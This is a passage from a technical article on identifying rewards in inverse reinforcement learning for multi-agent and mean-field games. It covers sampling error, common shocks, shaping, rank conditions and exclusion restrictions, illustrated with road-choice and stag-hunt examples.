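Chaos propagates when each agent has little influence on the others. One agent is 1/N of the population, so if transitions and policies are Lipschitz in μ, its effect on any other agent's next move is of order 1/N. For finite states and time steps, Iseri and Zhang use this to bound the expected gap between the observed and limiting distributions by a constant times 1/√N. At each step, the agents' random moves add an error of order 1/√N, and the existing error grows by at most a fixed factor. The constant can be large in long games, since a factor of 1.1 per step compounds to about 117 over 50 steps. The result doesn't cover the investment game because its transitions jump at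 the threshold.

The agents may instead play an exact equilibrium of the N-player game, which makes the proof harder because their policies change with N. *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games* (2018) covers a game with two states and several mean-field equilibria. In that game, the agents' trajectories approach independent ones at rate 1/√N, unless the population starts evenly split between the states. For continuous states of dimension d, *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games* (2015) gives an error bound proportional to N^(−1/(d+8)). In one dimension, halving that bound takes 512 times as many agents.

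The number of agents N and the number of demonstrations M have different effects. As an observer records more independent plays with 100 agents each, the shares converge to the state probabilities of the 100-agent game. These may differ slightly from the mean-field μ, and more plays do not remove this difference. If N grows within a single play, the shares converge to μ as long as propagation of chaos holds. *Probabilistic approach to finite state mean field games* (2017) shows that an agent can gain at most a constant times 1/√N by deviating from the mean-field policy, and this bound does not depend on M.

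### Shocks common to all agents

Dependence between people's choices does not vanish as their number grows if the same random event affects everyone. Suppose it rains on half of all mornings and road A is prone to flooding, so that 80% of drivers take A on dry mornings and 60% on wet ones. On any one morning, the observed share converges to 0.8 or 0.6 as the number of drivers grows, not to the long-run average of 0.7. The correlation between two drivers on the same morning is 0.01/0.21, or about 0.048, so data from one morning, however many drivers it includes, estimates the long-run average no more precisely than 21 independent drivers would.

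Carmona, Delarue and Lacker (2014), in *Mean field games with common noise*, study this situation in general. With only independent randomness, the population distribution in the limit follows a fixed path. Common noise does not average out, so the limit is random and equals the conditional distribution of an agent's state given the common noise.

The sample size for estimating the long-run average is the number of independent plays, not the number of agents. To get a valid standard error, the observer can compute the share separately for each play and divide the standard deviation of these shares by the square root of the number of plays. With very many drivers each morning, the standard deviation is 0.1, so the standard error after 100 mornings is 0.1/√100 = 0.01. This method also allows for any other dependence between agents in the same play.

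The long-run average may still be the wrong input for inferring the reward, because drivers who can see the weather respond to that morning's share rather than the average. With c = 1 and temperature 1, the two shares imply b = 1.99 on dry mornings and b = 0.61 on wet ones, an average of 1.30. Using the pooled share of 0.7 gives 1.25, and recording more mornings does not close the gap. Pooling data from several equilibria causes a similar error. If the city knows the weather, it can estimate b separately for dry and wet mornings. When c is known, one dry morning with enough drivers determines b for dry weather.

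Separating the data by shock is not enough when agents choose before they see it. Hahn, Kuersteiner and Mazzocco (2015), in *Estimation with Aggregate Shocks*, give an example with households that divide their income between a safe asset and a risky one. The risky return is a shock ν common to all households plus an independent household shock ε. A household's choice depends on the mean and variance of the total return, and its risk aversion is

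δ = (mean risky return − safe return) / (variance of risky return × share in risky asset).

An observer who records many households in one period puts the sample average and variance into this formula. The average converges to that period's ν, not to the mean return over all periods. The variance converges to σ_ε², the variance of the household shocks, and leaves out σ_ν², the variance of the common shock. Averaged over possible values of ν, the limit of the estimate is δ(1 + σ_ν²/σ_ε²), which is twice the true value if the two variances are equal. Knowing the period's ν does not help, because the households responded to the whole distribution of ν. The observer needs data from many periods to learn that distribution. In simulations of a larger model of education and work, Hahn and colleagues found that ignoring the common shock made estimated risk aversion five to six times too high.

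### One long trajectory

In a stationary mean-field game, the population distribution stays the same over time, so an observer can watch one agent for a long time instead of watching many agents. The estimate of μ(s) is then the fraction of time the agent spends in s. This does not work if μₜ changes with t, because one trajectory contains only one observation at each time.

Successive states of one agent are dependent, so the observer needs the ergodic theorem rather than the law of large numbers for independent draws. For a finite state space, the fraction of time the agent spends in each state s converges almost surely to μ(s) if the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, a condition called irreducibility. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025), in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, name irreducibility along with aperiodicity,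 which rules out fixed cycles. Without irreducibility, the time average can converge to the wrong distribution. For example, if the population lives in two unconnected towns, the observer learns nothing about one town from the trajectory of a resident of the other, however long it is.

Dependence over time also slows the convergence. Suppose a driver repeats the previous day's road 90% of the time and otherwise picks road A with probability 0.7. The driver takes A on 70% of days in the long run, but it takes about 1,900 days of that driver's choices to estimate this share as precisely as from one choice by each of 100 independent drivers.

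Anahtarci and colleagues average the time shares over several independent trajectories, each starting from the stationary distribution. If the recordings start elsewhere, for example with every agent at home, longer trajectories remove the resulting bias, but adding more trajectories of the same length does not.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) assumes ergodicity for every policy and every population distribution. Estimating μ requires ergodicity only at the equilibrium that produced the data, but the method also computes long-run averages for other policies. Both papers treat μ as known in their convergence proofs, so those proofs do not account for the error in μ̂. Anahtarci and colleagues argue that a small error changes their objective only slightly and leave finite-sample bounds to future work.

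## Which rewards support the same equilibrium

With unlimited data, the observer would know the exact equilibrium, including every action probability and the population distribution, but still could not distinguish between rewards that produce the same equilibrium. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) formalises this by treating the data source as a function f of the reward. If f(R) = f(R′), a learning algorithm with infinite data could converge to either R or R′. In a game, f(R) is the distribution of equilibrium play, and several kinds of change to the reward leave it unchanged.

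### Inequalities from a Nash equilibrium

From a Nash equilibrium, we learn only that no agent gains by deviating, which constrains the reward through inequalities. The zero reward satisfies all of them because it makes every outcome worth the same.

In the two-road example with p = 0.7, neither switching from A to B nor from B to A can be profitable, and the two inequalities together give the line b = 0.4c. If everyone takes road A, the only possible switch is from A to B, so the condition is b ≥ c, which holds on a two-dimensional region. Both b = c = 1 and b = 100, c = 1 satisfy it, but a toll of one unit on road A would move half the drivers to B under the first reward and none under the second.

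Freihaut and Ramponi derive a formula for the feasible set of a Markov game when each agent's equilibrium policy picks one action in every state. With one correction, agent i's reward for the joint action a in state s is

Rᵢ(s, a) = Vᵢ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′) − Aᵢ(s, a),

where the sum runs over next states s′. Vᵢ can be any function of the state, and it turns out to be the agent's expected return at the equilibrium. Aᵢ is the agent's loss relative to that return. It is zero at the equilibrium joint action and at least zero when agent i alone deviates. When another agent deviates, Aᵢ can have either sign, because the Nash condition never considers that case.

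The correction concerns this last case, where the published lemma sets Aᵢ to zero. In a game with a single move, this condition would force agent i's payoff to equal its equilibrium payoff whenever another agent deviates, which excludes most games. Freihaut and Ramponi's own definition and examples do not restrict these payoffs.

### One equilibrium, different games

The free payoffs can change what kind of game the agents are playing. The table shows a stag hunt and two other games that Freihaut and Ramponi list as feasible when an observer sees both hunters choose the stag. Each cell lists hunter 1's payoff first.

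| Choices of hunters 1 and 2 | Stag hunt | Stag always better | Mismatches are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 3 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, stag | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, hare | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The observation implies only that each hunter does at least as well with the stag as with the hare when the other chooses the stag. All three games satisfy this condition. In the middle game, the stag is better whatever the other hunter does, so the hare equilibrium disappears. It also disappears in the last game, and both outcomes in which the hunters choose differently become equilibria.

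Freihaut and Ramponi extend this to a Markov game to show how much players can lose by learning from the wrong reward. Two players each choose one of two actions. If they match, one receives 3 and the other 2, and both then receive 1 at every later step. If they mismatch, both receive nothing forever. The observer sees them match on the first action, but one feasible reward makes both mismatches equilibria as well. Players who learn from that reward may mismatch, and a player could then gain at least 1/(1 − γ) under the true reward by switching actions. At γ = 0.9, the gain is 11 or 12.

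With two players and two actions, these mismatches can be equilibria alongside the observed match only if some player is exactly indifferent between the actions. An observer could exclude rewards that allow this indifference by requiring a strict preference for the observed action. For a single agent, a strict preference in every state would make the observed policy the only optimal one. In the stag hunt, however, this requirement would not constrain the payoffs when both hunt hares, so the observer could not tell whether that outcome is also an equilibrium.

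Freihaut and Ramponi also define a smaller feasible set, which contains only rewards that support every equilibrium of the true game. They acknowledge that this set is hard to use, since computing even one Nash equilibrium is intractable in general.

### Scale and temperature

Multiplying an agent's reward by a positive constant preserves the agent's Nash inequalities, and each agent can have a different constant. The observer therefore cannot learn whether one agent cares more about the outcome than another, and cannot find the best outcome for the group by adding up the recovered rewards.

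If the temperature τ of a noisy equilibrium is unknown, a share of 0.7 on road A implies b − 0.4c = τ log(7/3), so any pair (b, c) with b > 0.4c fits at some temperature. The feasible set is a region, as in the Nash case where everyone takes road A.

Setting the temperature to 1, as Chen and colleagues do, does not affect predicted choices when every part of the reward has the same unknown scale, but it can cause errors if the observer adds a term of known size. Suppose the true values are b = 2.5, c = 2 and τ = 2. An observer who assumes τ = 1 and makes no other mistake recovers b = 1.25 and c = 1. A toll that lowers drivers' true reward by one unit would reduce the share on road A from 70% to 62%. The observer predicts 54%, because the recovered values of b and c are half the true ones while the toll is still counted as one unit.

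### Reward shaping

Potential shaping preserves equilibria, just as it preserves a single agent's optimal policies. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) prove this in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* for Markov games with any number of agents, each of which can have its own potential Φᵢ. At an equilibrium, the shaping lowers agent i's expected return from every joint action in state s by the same amount, Φᵢ(s), so the agent's preferences among actions and all the Nash equilibria stay the same.

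Lu and colleagues also prove a converse. If the added reward depends only on s and s′ and does not have the form γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s), it changes the equilibrium of at least one game. In a particular game, though, other changes to the reward may also leave the observed equilibrium unchanged, so shaping is not the only source of ambiguity.

Shaped rewards can give wrong predictions when the environment changes. Suppose turning left at a junction leads to a bridge, γ = 0.9, and the potential is 10 on the bridge and 0 elsewhere. Shaping then adds 9 to the reward for turning left and subtracts 10 for leaving the bridge one step later. Discounted to the junction, that penalty is worth −9, so it cancels the bonus. If the observer has recorded the reward by state and action, and the city then reroutes the left turn to a ferry, the bonus remains but the penalty no longer applies, so the recovered reward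 will wrongly favour turning left.

The theorem requires the potential to be zero in terminal states. After T steps, the shaping terms add up to γᵀΦᵢ(s_T) − Φᵢ(s₀), and the agent may influence the terminal state s_T. If the potential differed between terminal states, shaping would give the agent a reason to prefer some over others.

Chen and colleagues extend shaping to mean-field games with potentials g(s, μ) that depend on both the state and the population. An agent takes the path of the population distribution as given, so g(s, μₜ) is a fixed number for each state and time, and the same cancellation occurs. They prove that shaping preserves both Nash and noisy equilibria, but their theorem omits the condition on the final potential, without which the result can fail. In the two-road example with b = 1.25, c = 1 and temperature 1, suppose the game ends on the chosen road and the potential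 is 1 on road A and 0 on road B. Shaping then adds 1 to b, and the share on A rises from 70% to 83%.

Chen and colleagues show that other changes can matter with a game in which agents move left or right and each loses an amount equal to the share of agents on its side. In equilibrium, half go each way. They then penalise every move to the left by 1 and report that a quarter of the agents go left. That split maximises the average reward, but in the Nash equilibrium nobody goes left. The equilibrium still changes, so their conclusion holds.

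Adding another agent's reward usually changes the equilibrium too. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which each player receives the sum of both players' rewards. With the payoffs from Goeree and colleagues' example, the total is 14 if both cooperate, 12 if one defects and 8 if both defect, so mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium.

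### Payoffs averaged over opponents' actions

An agent that chooses at the same time as its opponent compares its actions by their average payoff over what the opponent might do. For the row player of a matrix game, Liao and colleagues write the noisy equilibrium condition as

Σ_b ν(b) [Q(a, b) − Q(1, b)] = τ log(μ(a)/μ(1)),

where Q(a, b) is the row player's payoff, and μ and ν are the row and column players' action probabilities. The right side is known if the temperature is, but it determines only an average of payoff differences. If the players have m and n actions, a zero-sum game has mn payoffs and the two players' conditions supply m + n − 2 equations. With three actions each, that is four equations for nine payoffs. Recording which actions occur together does not help, because the players choose independently and the probability of each pair is just μ(a)ν(b).

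Suppose the column player chooses left or right with equal probability. In one game, the row player gains 1 by choosing up instead of down, whatever the column player does. In another, up is better than down by 3 against left and worse by 1 against right. The average advantage is 1 in both games, so at temperature 1 the row player chooses up 73% of the time in each. If the column player later chooses left only 20% of the time, the row player still chooses up 73% of the time in the first game, but only 45% in the second.

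The row player's payoff can also include any amount that depends only on the column player's action. This amount cancels from every difference in payoff between the row player's actions, so the observer cannot tell whether the row player benefits from what the column player does. Unlike the ambiguity caused by averaging in the previous example, this one remains however the column player's behaviour changes.

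In a Markov game, averaging and shaping occur together. With π₁ and π₂ for the two agents' policies, Freihaut and Ramponi show that a reward R for agent 1 is feasible if and only if some function V of the state satisfies

Σ_b π₂(b | s) R(s, a, b) = τ log π₁(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_{s′} Σ_b π₂(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′).

The observer can choose V freely because of shaping. For each s and a, the equation then fixes only the average of R over b, so all but one of the rewards R(s, a, b) are also free. With two states and two actions per agent, agent 1 has eight unknown rewards. The observed policies give two equations after V is eliminated, which leaves a six-dimensional set of rewards.

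Liu and Lin (2026) prove in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* that resolving the two ambiguities requires different data. Their example is a firm deciding whether to enter a market with a rival. The firm's profit may be high when the rival is in and low when the rival is out, or it may not depend on the rival at all, and average profit can be the same in both cases. If payoffs are otherwise unrestricted and the transition probabilities stay the same, observing the firm against more rival policies never removes the ambiguity from shaping. Changing the transition probabilities never reveals payoff differences that average out under every observed rival policy.

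### Other populations and unvisited states

In a mean-field game, the population distribution replaces the opponents' policies. Suppose the observer adds a term h(s, a, μ) to the reward that is zero at every observed distribution μₜ. Each agent treats the population as fixed, so its best response to the observed population does not change. The population condition does not involve the reward. The observed equilibrium therefore remains an equilibrium, whatever values h takes at other distributions.

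The feasible line in the two-road example illustrates this. Raising c by Δ and b by 0.4Δ changes A's advantage by −2Δ(p − 0.7), which is zero at the observed share. If the observer does not assume that congestion costs are linear, A's advantage at temperature 1 could be any function of p that equals log(7/3) at p = 0.7. Drivers might even prefer a crowded road, with an advantage of log(7/3) + 10(p − 0.7). Shares of about 0.2%, 70% and 97% are then all equilibria.

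Adding the term h is only guaranteed to preserve the observed equilibrium, whereas shaping with a population-dependent potential preserves best responses to every population. If μₜ changes over time, h must be zero at several distributions, which restricts it more. In a stationary game the observer sees only one distribution, so learning how the reward depends on other distributions requires an assumption about the reward's form.

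Demonstrations don't show what agents would do in states that no demonstration visits. At most, the fact that agents don't go to those states limits how high their values can be. In Freihaut and Ramponi's matching game, the players match on the first action, so they never reach the state after a mismatch or the state after a match on the second action. One player acting alone could cause a mismatch, so the value of that state must be low enough that neither player wants to. Reaching the other state requires both players to deviate, so its rewards can take any value.

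In a noisy equilibrium every available action has positive probability, so with enough demonstrations the observer sees every state that some sequence of actions can reach, though this may take a very long time. At temperature 1, an agent with two actions picks the worse one about once in 22,000 choices if it is worth 10 less than the other. Even with noise, the observer never sees a state that no sequence of actions can reach, such as driving on a road the city has yet to build.

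### Two kinds of uniqueness

Freihaut and Ramponi propose noisy equilibria, which they call entropy-regularised, as a remedy for the ambiguity of Nash equilibria. The logit formula replaces inequalities with equations and rules out the zero reward unless agents choose completely at random. In their experiments on simple games, rewards recovered from noisy equilibria correlated more strongly with the true rewards than those recovered from Nash equilibria. The rewards from noisy equilibria also created no new pure equilibria (Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises).

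Freihaut and Ramponi also say that entropy regularisation makes the equilibrium unique. This is true of two-player zero-sum games at any positive temperature, but it can fail in other games when the temperature is low. At temperature 1, the stag hunt from the table has one noisy equilibrium, in which each hunter chooses the stag about 6% of the time. At temperature 0.25 it has three. The hunters almost never choose the stag in one, and choose it 87% and 97% of the time in the others.

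Many rewards may share an equilibrium, even when each reward has only one. In the stag hunt at temperature 1, the hare is worth 2.76 more than the stag on average, given how often the other hunter chooses each. A second game, in which the hare is worth 2.76 more whatever the other hunter does, has a single noisy equilibrium with the same probabilities. However, both hunters choosing the stag is a Nash equilibrium only in the stag hunt. An observer who saw the second game and inferred a stag hunt would therefore add a pure equilibrium that the second game lacks, so Freihaut and Ramponi's experimental result does not hold in general.

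*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also separates these two questions. It notes that when the noisy equilibrium is unique, there is no doubt about which equilibrium the observer sees, but the agents' own rewards remain as ambiguous as a single agent's.

A reward can also be identified exactly and still support several equilibria. Suppose drivers prefer company and A's advantage is b + 5(2p − 1), where the city knows the 5 but not b. At temperature 1, a share of 70% is consistent only with b = −1.15. But with that b, shares of 0.2% and 97% are also equilibria, so the city cannot be sure which equilibrium drivers would reach after a change to the roads.

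Consistency for the true reward requires that each equilibrium be supported by only one reward. A unique equilibrium for each reward serves other purposes, such as making the likelihood of the data well defined and making it possible to predict behaviour from a recovered reward.

### Estimating the feasible set from samples

Freihaut and Ramponi bound the number of samples needed to estimate the feasible set from a noisy equilibrium of two agents. Their bound is of order

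γ²R²_max |S||A||B| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε² Δ⁴_min),

up to logarithmic factors. R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, and |A| and |B| are the numbers of actions. The result assumes that each agent takes every action with probability at least Δ_min in every state. It also assumes a generative model, which lets the observer choose any state and joint action and sample what happens next. An observer with only M recorded trajectories cannot do this, and Freihaut and Ramponi leave that case to future work.

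The tolerance ε limits how much each agent can gain by deviating from its policy. For every reward in the true feasible set, the estimated set must contain one whose equilibrium policies stay within this limit when gains are measured under the true-set reward. Every reward in the estimated set must likewise have such a match in the true set. More samples therefore improve the estimate of the feasible set but do not shrink the true set.

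The bound grows quickly as behaviour becomes less noisy. In the stag hunt at temperature 1, Δ_min is about 0.06, so the factor 1/Δ⁴_min is about 80,000. Lowering the temperature makes Δ_min smaller, although the appendix suggests a small regularisation parameter, which means a low temperature, to keep it large. With n agents, the product |A||B| becomes the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially in n.

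The proof also wrongly bounds 1/(π₂(b | s) π̂₂(b | s)), where π̂₂ is the estimated policy, by a quantity that tends to zero as the number of samples grows. The product of two probabilities is at most 1, so its reciprocal is at least 1. Once the estimates are accurate enough, 2/Δ²_min is a valid bound and the estimated set still converges. But combining this bound with the paper's bound on errors in log-probabilities gives a term that grows like 1/Δ⁶_min, so the proof does not establish the stated fourth power.

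## Conditions that single out one reward

An observer can remove the ambiguity by restricting the set of possible rewards or by collecting data from more than one equilibrium. In the two-road example with temperature 1, a share of 0.7 on road A gives the single equation b − 0.4c = 0.847, which describes a line of possible rewards. If the city already knows that c = 1, the equation identifies the reward by giving b = 1.247. However, b is only as accurate as the assumed c, which the city cannot check from the data. In larger games, noisy behaviour also gives linear equations in the reward, and the reward is identified if they have exactly one solution.

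### The rank condition in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, the row player receives Q(a, b) and the column player loses the same amount. Let μ and ν be their action probabilities. Dividing the logit formula for μ(a) by the one for μ(1) and taking logarithms gives the row player's equilibrium condition,

Σ_b ν(b) [Q(a, b) − Q(1, b)] = τ log(μ(a)/μ(1)) for a = 2, …, m.

The column player wants Q to be small, so the same steps give

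Σ_a μ(a) [Q(a, b) − Q(a, 1)] = −τ log(ν(b)/ν(1)) for b = 2, …, n.

These are m + n − 2 equations in mn payoffs. To reduce the number of unknowns, Liao and colleagues assume that Q(a, b) = θ₁φ₁(a, b) + … + θ_dφ_d(a, b), where the observer knows the features φ but not the d weights θ. The equations then take the form

Xθ = τy.

Each row of the matrix X contains the differences in features between two actions, averaged over the opponent's play, and y contains the signed log-ratios. Liao and colleagues prove that the equilibrium determines θ if and only if X has rank d.

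If X has rank d, at most one weight vector satisfies the equations, because X maps the difference between any two solutions to zero and a matrix of rank d maps only the zero vector to zero. If the rank is below d, some non-zero vector v satisfies Xv = 0, so adding any multiple of v to θ gives another solution. The players' behaviour stays the same under the new weights, because a zero-sum game has only one noisy equilibrium at a given temperature.

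The rank cannot exceed the number of rows, so d can be at most m + n − 2. The features therefore have to come from knowledge of the game, and if they are wrong, the solution is wrong even if it is unique. Duplicate features also break the rank condition, although the payoffs themselves may still be determined.

### Matching pennies

The equations can outnumber the unknowns and still not determine the reward. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The row player wins an unknown stake θ if the coins match and loses θ if they do not. This gives two equations in one unknown. By symmetry, both players choose heads half the time, whatever the stake. Heads and tails then have the same average payoff, so both entries of X are zero. Both equations reduce to 0 · θ = 0, X has rank zero, and any number of demonstrations would leave the stake unknown.

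Liao and colleagues interpret the rank condition as requiring the players to explore their actions sufficiently. Matching pennies shows that exploration is not enough, since the players already use both actions as evenly as possible.

The problem can be hard to see in a sample because observed frequencies are rarely exactly one half. Suppose that in 100 plays the row player shows heads 52 times and the column player 49 times. At temperature 1, the row player's equation is 0.04θ = −0.08, which gives θ = −2, while the column player's is −0.08θ = −0.04, which gives θ = 0.5. The estimated matrix has rank one only because of sampling noise in its entries.

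An asymmetry in the payoffs can solve the problem. Suppose the row player wins 2θ when both show heads, with the other payoffs unchanged. If p and q are the row and column players' probabilities of heads, the equations at temperature 1 are

(5q − 2)θ = log(p/(1 − p)) and (5p − 2)θ = −log(q/(1 − q)).

A stake of 1 gives p = 0.489 and q = 0.391. The coefficient in the column player's equation is then 0.443, and the equation gives θ = 1.

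The stake becomes harder to recover as play becomes less noisy. At a stake of 10, the column player's coefficient has fallen to 0.044. In the Nash equilibrium of this game, both players show heads 40% of the time for every positive stake, so both coefficients are zero. The same happens in any zero-sum game where the Nash equilibrium uses every action. Players are then indifferent between their actions, so Xθ = 0, and the rank condition fails unless all the weights are zero.

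### Markov games

Liao and colleagues extend the condition to zero-sum Markov games with H steps. They apply the same equations in each state to Q_h(s, a, b), the expected return from a joint action at step h, and assume that it is linear in d features. Stacking the equations for all states gives a matrix X_h with |S|(m + n − 2) rows. If X_h has rank d, the policies at step h determine Q_h. The reward then follows from

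r_h(s, a, b) = Q_h(s, a, b) − γ Σ_{s′} P_h(s′ | s, a, b) V_{h+1}(s′),

where V_{h+1} is the equilibrium return from the next step onwards. This requires the transition probabilities, which the observer must know or estimate. Liao and colleagues state that r_h is unique if and only if the rank condition holds at step h and every later step.

The published assumptions also make the transition probabilities linear in the same features. Since these probabilities sum to 1, some linear combination of the features equals 1 everywhere. Adding a constant to every payoff does not change payoff differences, so X_h maps this combination to zero and has rank at most d − 1. The published condition therefore cannot hold under these assumptions. A rank of d − 1 still determines Q_h up to an added constant, which does not affect play.

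The other correction weakens the condition. V_{h+1} depends only on Q_{h+1} and the policies at step h + 1, so rank d − 1 at steps h and h + 1 is enough to determine r_h up to a constant, regardless of later steps.

Singling out one reward depends mostly on the linear form, because four states and five actions per player give only 32 equations at each step for 100 values of Q_h. The features must also exclude any reward that depends on the state alone, unless it is the same in every state, because such a reward cancels from the payoff differences. They could not represent, for example, a driver's enjoyment of being on a particular road.

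### Unknown temperature

If the temperature τ is also unknown, the equations can determine only the ratio θ/τ, and they do so when X has rank d. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* fixes the scale by assuming that the observer knows the norm of θ, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The temperature is then the norm of θ divided by the norm of θ/τ.

The identification theorem assumes the rank condition, a known positive norm and play that is not uniform, but the third assumption follows from the first two. If both players chose uniformly, y would be zero and so would Xθ. Since X has rank d, θ would then be zero, contradicting its positive norm. In matching pennies, where the rank condition fails, knowing the size of the stake would leave the temperature completely undetermined.

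An observer will rarely know the norm of a reward. The norm depends on the units of the features, so it changes if a city measures travel time in minutes instead of hours. Assuming the wrong norm multiplies the estimated weights and temperature by the same factor but leaves the relative weights correct. For example, if the true norm is 5 and the true temperature is 2, an observer who assumes a norm of 1 will infer a temperature of 0.4.

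In the Markov game version, the observer must know the norm of the weights in Q instead of the norm of the reward weights. This assumption is harder to justify because Q includes future returns. A payment of known size, such as a toll, is often a more natural way to fix the scale.

### Several environments

The main single-agent results use data from several environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that one noisy policy is compatible with exactly the rewards

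r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where v can be any function of the state. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S||A| rewards but only |S|(|A| − 1) independent action probabilities, which leaves |S| free numbers. The observer cannot tell whether an agent likes an action for its immediate reward or for the states it leads to.

Suppose the observer also sees an agent with the same reward in another environment, with different transition probabilities or a different discount factor. Each environment has its own formula for r(s, a), and setting the two formulas equal gives |S||A| linear equations in the 2|S| unknown values of v₁ and v₂. The equations cannot determine all of these values, because adding a constant to the reward changes v₁ and v₂ without changing either policy. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from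 Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the reward is identified up to this constant if and only if the coefficient matrix has rank 2|S| − 1.

The coefficients depend only on the transition probabilities and discount factors, so an observer who knows these can check the condition before recording any behaviour. In a zero-sum game, the observer cannot do this because X depends on the equilibrium itself.

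If only the discount factor differs, the condition is simpler. The differences between a reference action's transition probability matrix and those of the other actions, when stacked, must have rank |S| − 1. With two states and the actions "stay" and "move", the rank is one, as required. If both actions always led to the same next state, the rank would be zero and a second discount factor would not help. The observer must also know both discount factors and have reason to believe that the agents share a reward.

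Some ambiguities remain in every environment. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward cannot be identified, however many agents are observed, if the state includes an exogenous variable, one whose next value depends only on its current value. For example, a driver may enjoy sunny days whatever road they take. No action affects the weather, so this enjoyment adds the same amount to the return of every policy and does not affect the driver's choices.

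Rolland and colleagues also study rewards that are linear in d known features, which adds the d weights to the unknowns but removes the freedom to choose a separate reward for every state and action. If no combination of the features is constant, a rank of 2|S| + d identifies the reward exactly. Otherwise, a rank of 2|S| + d − 1 identifies it up to a constant. If the reward is instead assumed to depend only on the state, a single agent's behaviour identifies it up to a constant under the same rank condition that makes two discount factors sufficient.

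Checking any of these conditions with estimated transition probabilities can be misleading because, as Rolland and colleagues warn, small errors can change the rank of a matrix, as sampling noise did in matching pennies. A more informative test is whether the smallest singular value that should be positive is large compared with the estimation error. A singular value measures how much a matrix stretches a vector in a particular direction, so a very small one means the data barely constrain some combination of the unknowns.

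### Several groups of agents

In a game, an agent's environment also changes when its partners do. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* uses this to separate what agents want for themselves from their concern for others. In a group of n agents, agent i's reward is

Rᵢ = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + (λᵢ/(n − 1)) Σ_{k≠i} r_k(s, a_k),

where r is an agent's intrinsic reward and λᵢ is agent i's altruism level. A level of zero means that the agent is selfish, and a negative level means that it wants others to do badly.

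Even with known altruism levels, one group's behaviour leaves the intrinsic rewards ambiguous because of shaping. The remedy is to observe each agent in two groups where its partners behave differently, so that the same action leads to the next states with different probabilities. The required rank is again 2|S| − 1, but the matrix now contains transition probabilities averaged over the partners' policies. If the matrix has this rank for every agent, then by the paper's main theorem the data determine all altruism levels exactly and all intrinsic rewards up to a constant.

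Collecting these data can require only one agent beyond the original n, which is enough to form three groups that include every agent at least twice. With three agents playing in pairs, for example, the groups are the three possible pairs.

The theorem still needs another condition. In a game with one state, the matrix always has rank one, which equals 2|S| − 1. But each agent's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and its own action, so with one state no agent can affect another's. An altruist and a selfish agent with the same intrinsic reward then behave identically, and no choice of groups reveals their altruism levels. At a minimum, an agent must be able to influence states that matter to its partners.

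The model also assumes that agents know one another's intrinsic rewards, that their altruism does not depend on their partners, and that all agents have the same known temperature. According to the paper, the rank condition is hard to verify in practice, so the paper's algorithms are Bayesian. They start with a prior distribution over rewards and update it with data from whatever groups are available.

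Simulations support collecting demonstrations from several groups. In random games with three players and 512 states, the most accurate method's altruism error fell from 0.352 with demonstrations from one group to 0.024 with the same number of demonstrations from four groups. Random guessing would give an error of 1. The error of a method that computes the noisy equilibrium directly fell less, from 0.059 to 0.040, possibly because its prior and the assumed form of the rewards had already resolved much of the ambiguity.

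The researchers also test whether the recovered rewards predict behaviour at new altruism levels. Three simulated chefs work in pairs, and each is rewarded for cooking, delivering dishes or both. In the demonstrations, all the chefs are slightly antisocial. The researchers then use the recovered intrinsic rewards to train an artificial partner at altruism levels from −8 to 8, and compare the human-role chef's return with its return when the partner is trained on the true rewards. The error was 0.025 with data from all three pairs and 0.330 with data from one pair.

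### Exclusion restrictions

Economists often use an exclusion restriction to identify payoffs in games. They assume that some observed variable affects one player's payoff but not another's. When this variable changes, the first player behaves differently, and the other player's response reveals payoffs that a single equilibrium would show only as an average.

In the earlier example, the row player chooses up 73% of the time at temperature 1 when the column player chooses left half the time. This shows only that x and y, the advantages of up against left and against right, average 1. Suppose a subsidy paid only to the column player reduces the probability of left to 20%, and the row player then chooses up 45% of the time. This gives a second equation, 0.2x + 0.8y = −0.2, so x = 3 and y = −1.

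If payoffs are unrestricted, the observer needs one independent pattern of opponents' play for each joint action the opponents can take. Ten rivals that each decide whether to enter a market have 1,024 joint actions. If a firm's profit depends only on how many rivals enter, 11 patterns can be enough.

Finding a variable that has no direct effect on the other player is difficult. *Estimating Static Models of Strategic Interaction* (Bajari, Hong and colleagues, 2006) studies equity analysts' recommendations for high-technology stocks between 1998 and 2003 and finds that strategic motives appear to matter. In a setting like this, an exclusion restriction would require a variable that affects one analyst's recommendation and affects the others' recommendations only through that one. News about the company would not qualify, because it affects every analyst's view of the stock.

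In *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information* (Bajari, Hong and Ryan, 2010), the players know one another's payoffs. The paper combines exclusion restrictions with identification at infinity, which relies on extreme values of a variable at which a player's action is almost certain. For example, if a rival's costs are so high that it almost never enters, the other firm's choices reveal its profit from being alone in the market. This avoids much of the strategic problem but requires data from cases that may be rare.

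In a game with several steps, changing the rivals' behaviour is not always enough to single out one reward, because reward shaping does not change a player's best response, whatever the rivals do. If payoffs are otherwise unrestricted, the observer also needs changes in the transition probabilities.

### Two populations of drivers

In the two-road example, a subsidy can supply the missing equation. Suppose the city observes a second population with the same b and c, whose drivers receive a known subsidy of 1 for taking road A. At temperature 1, about 83.0% of them take it. The two populations give

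b − 0.4c = 0.847

b + 1 − 0.660c = 1.587.

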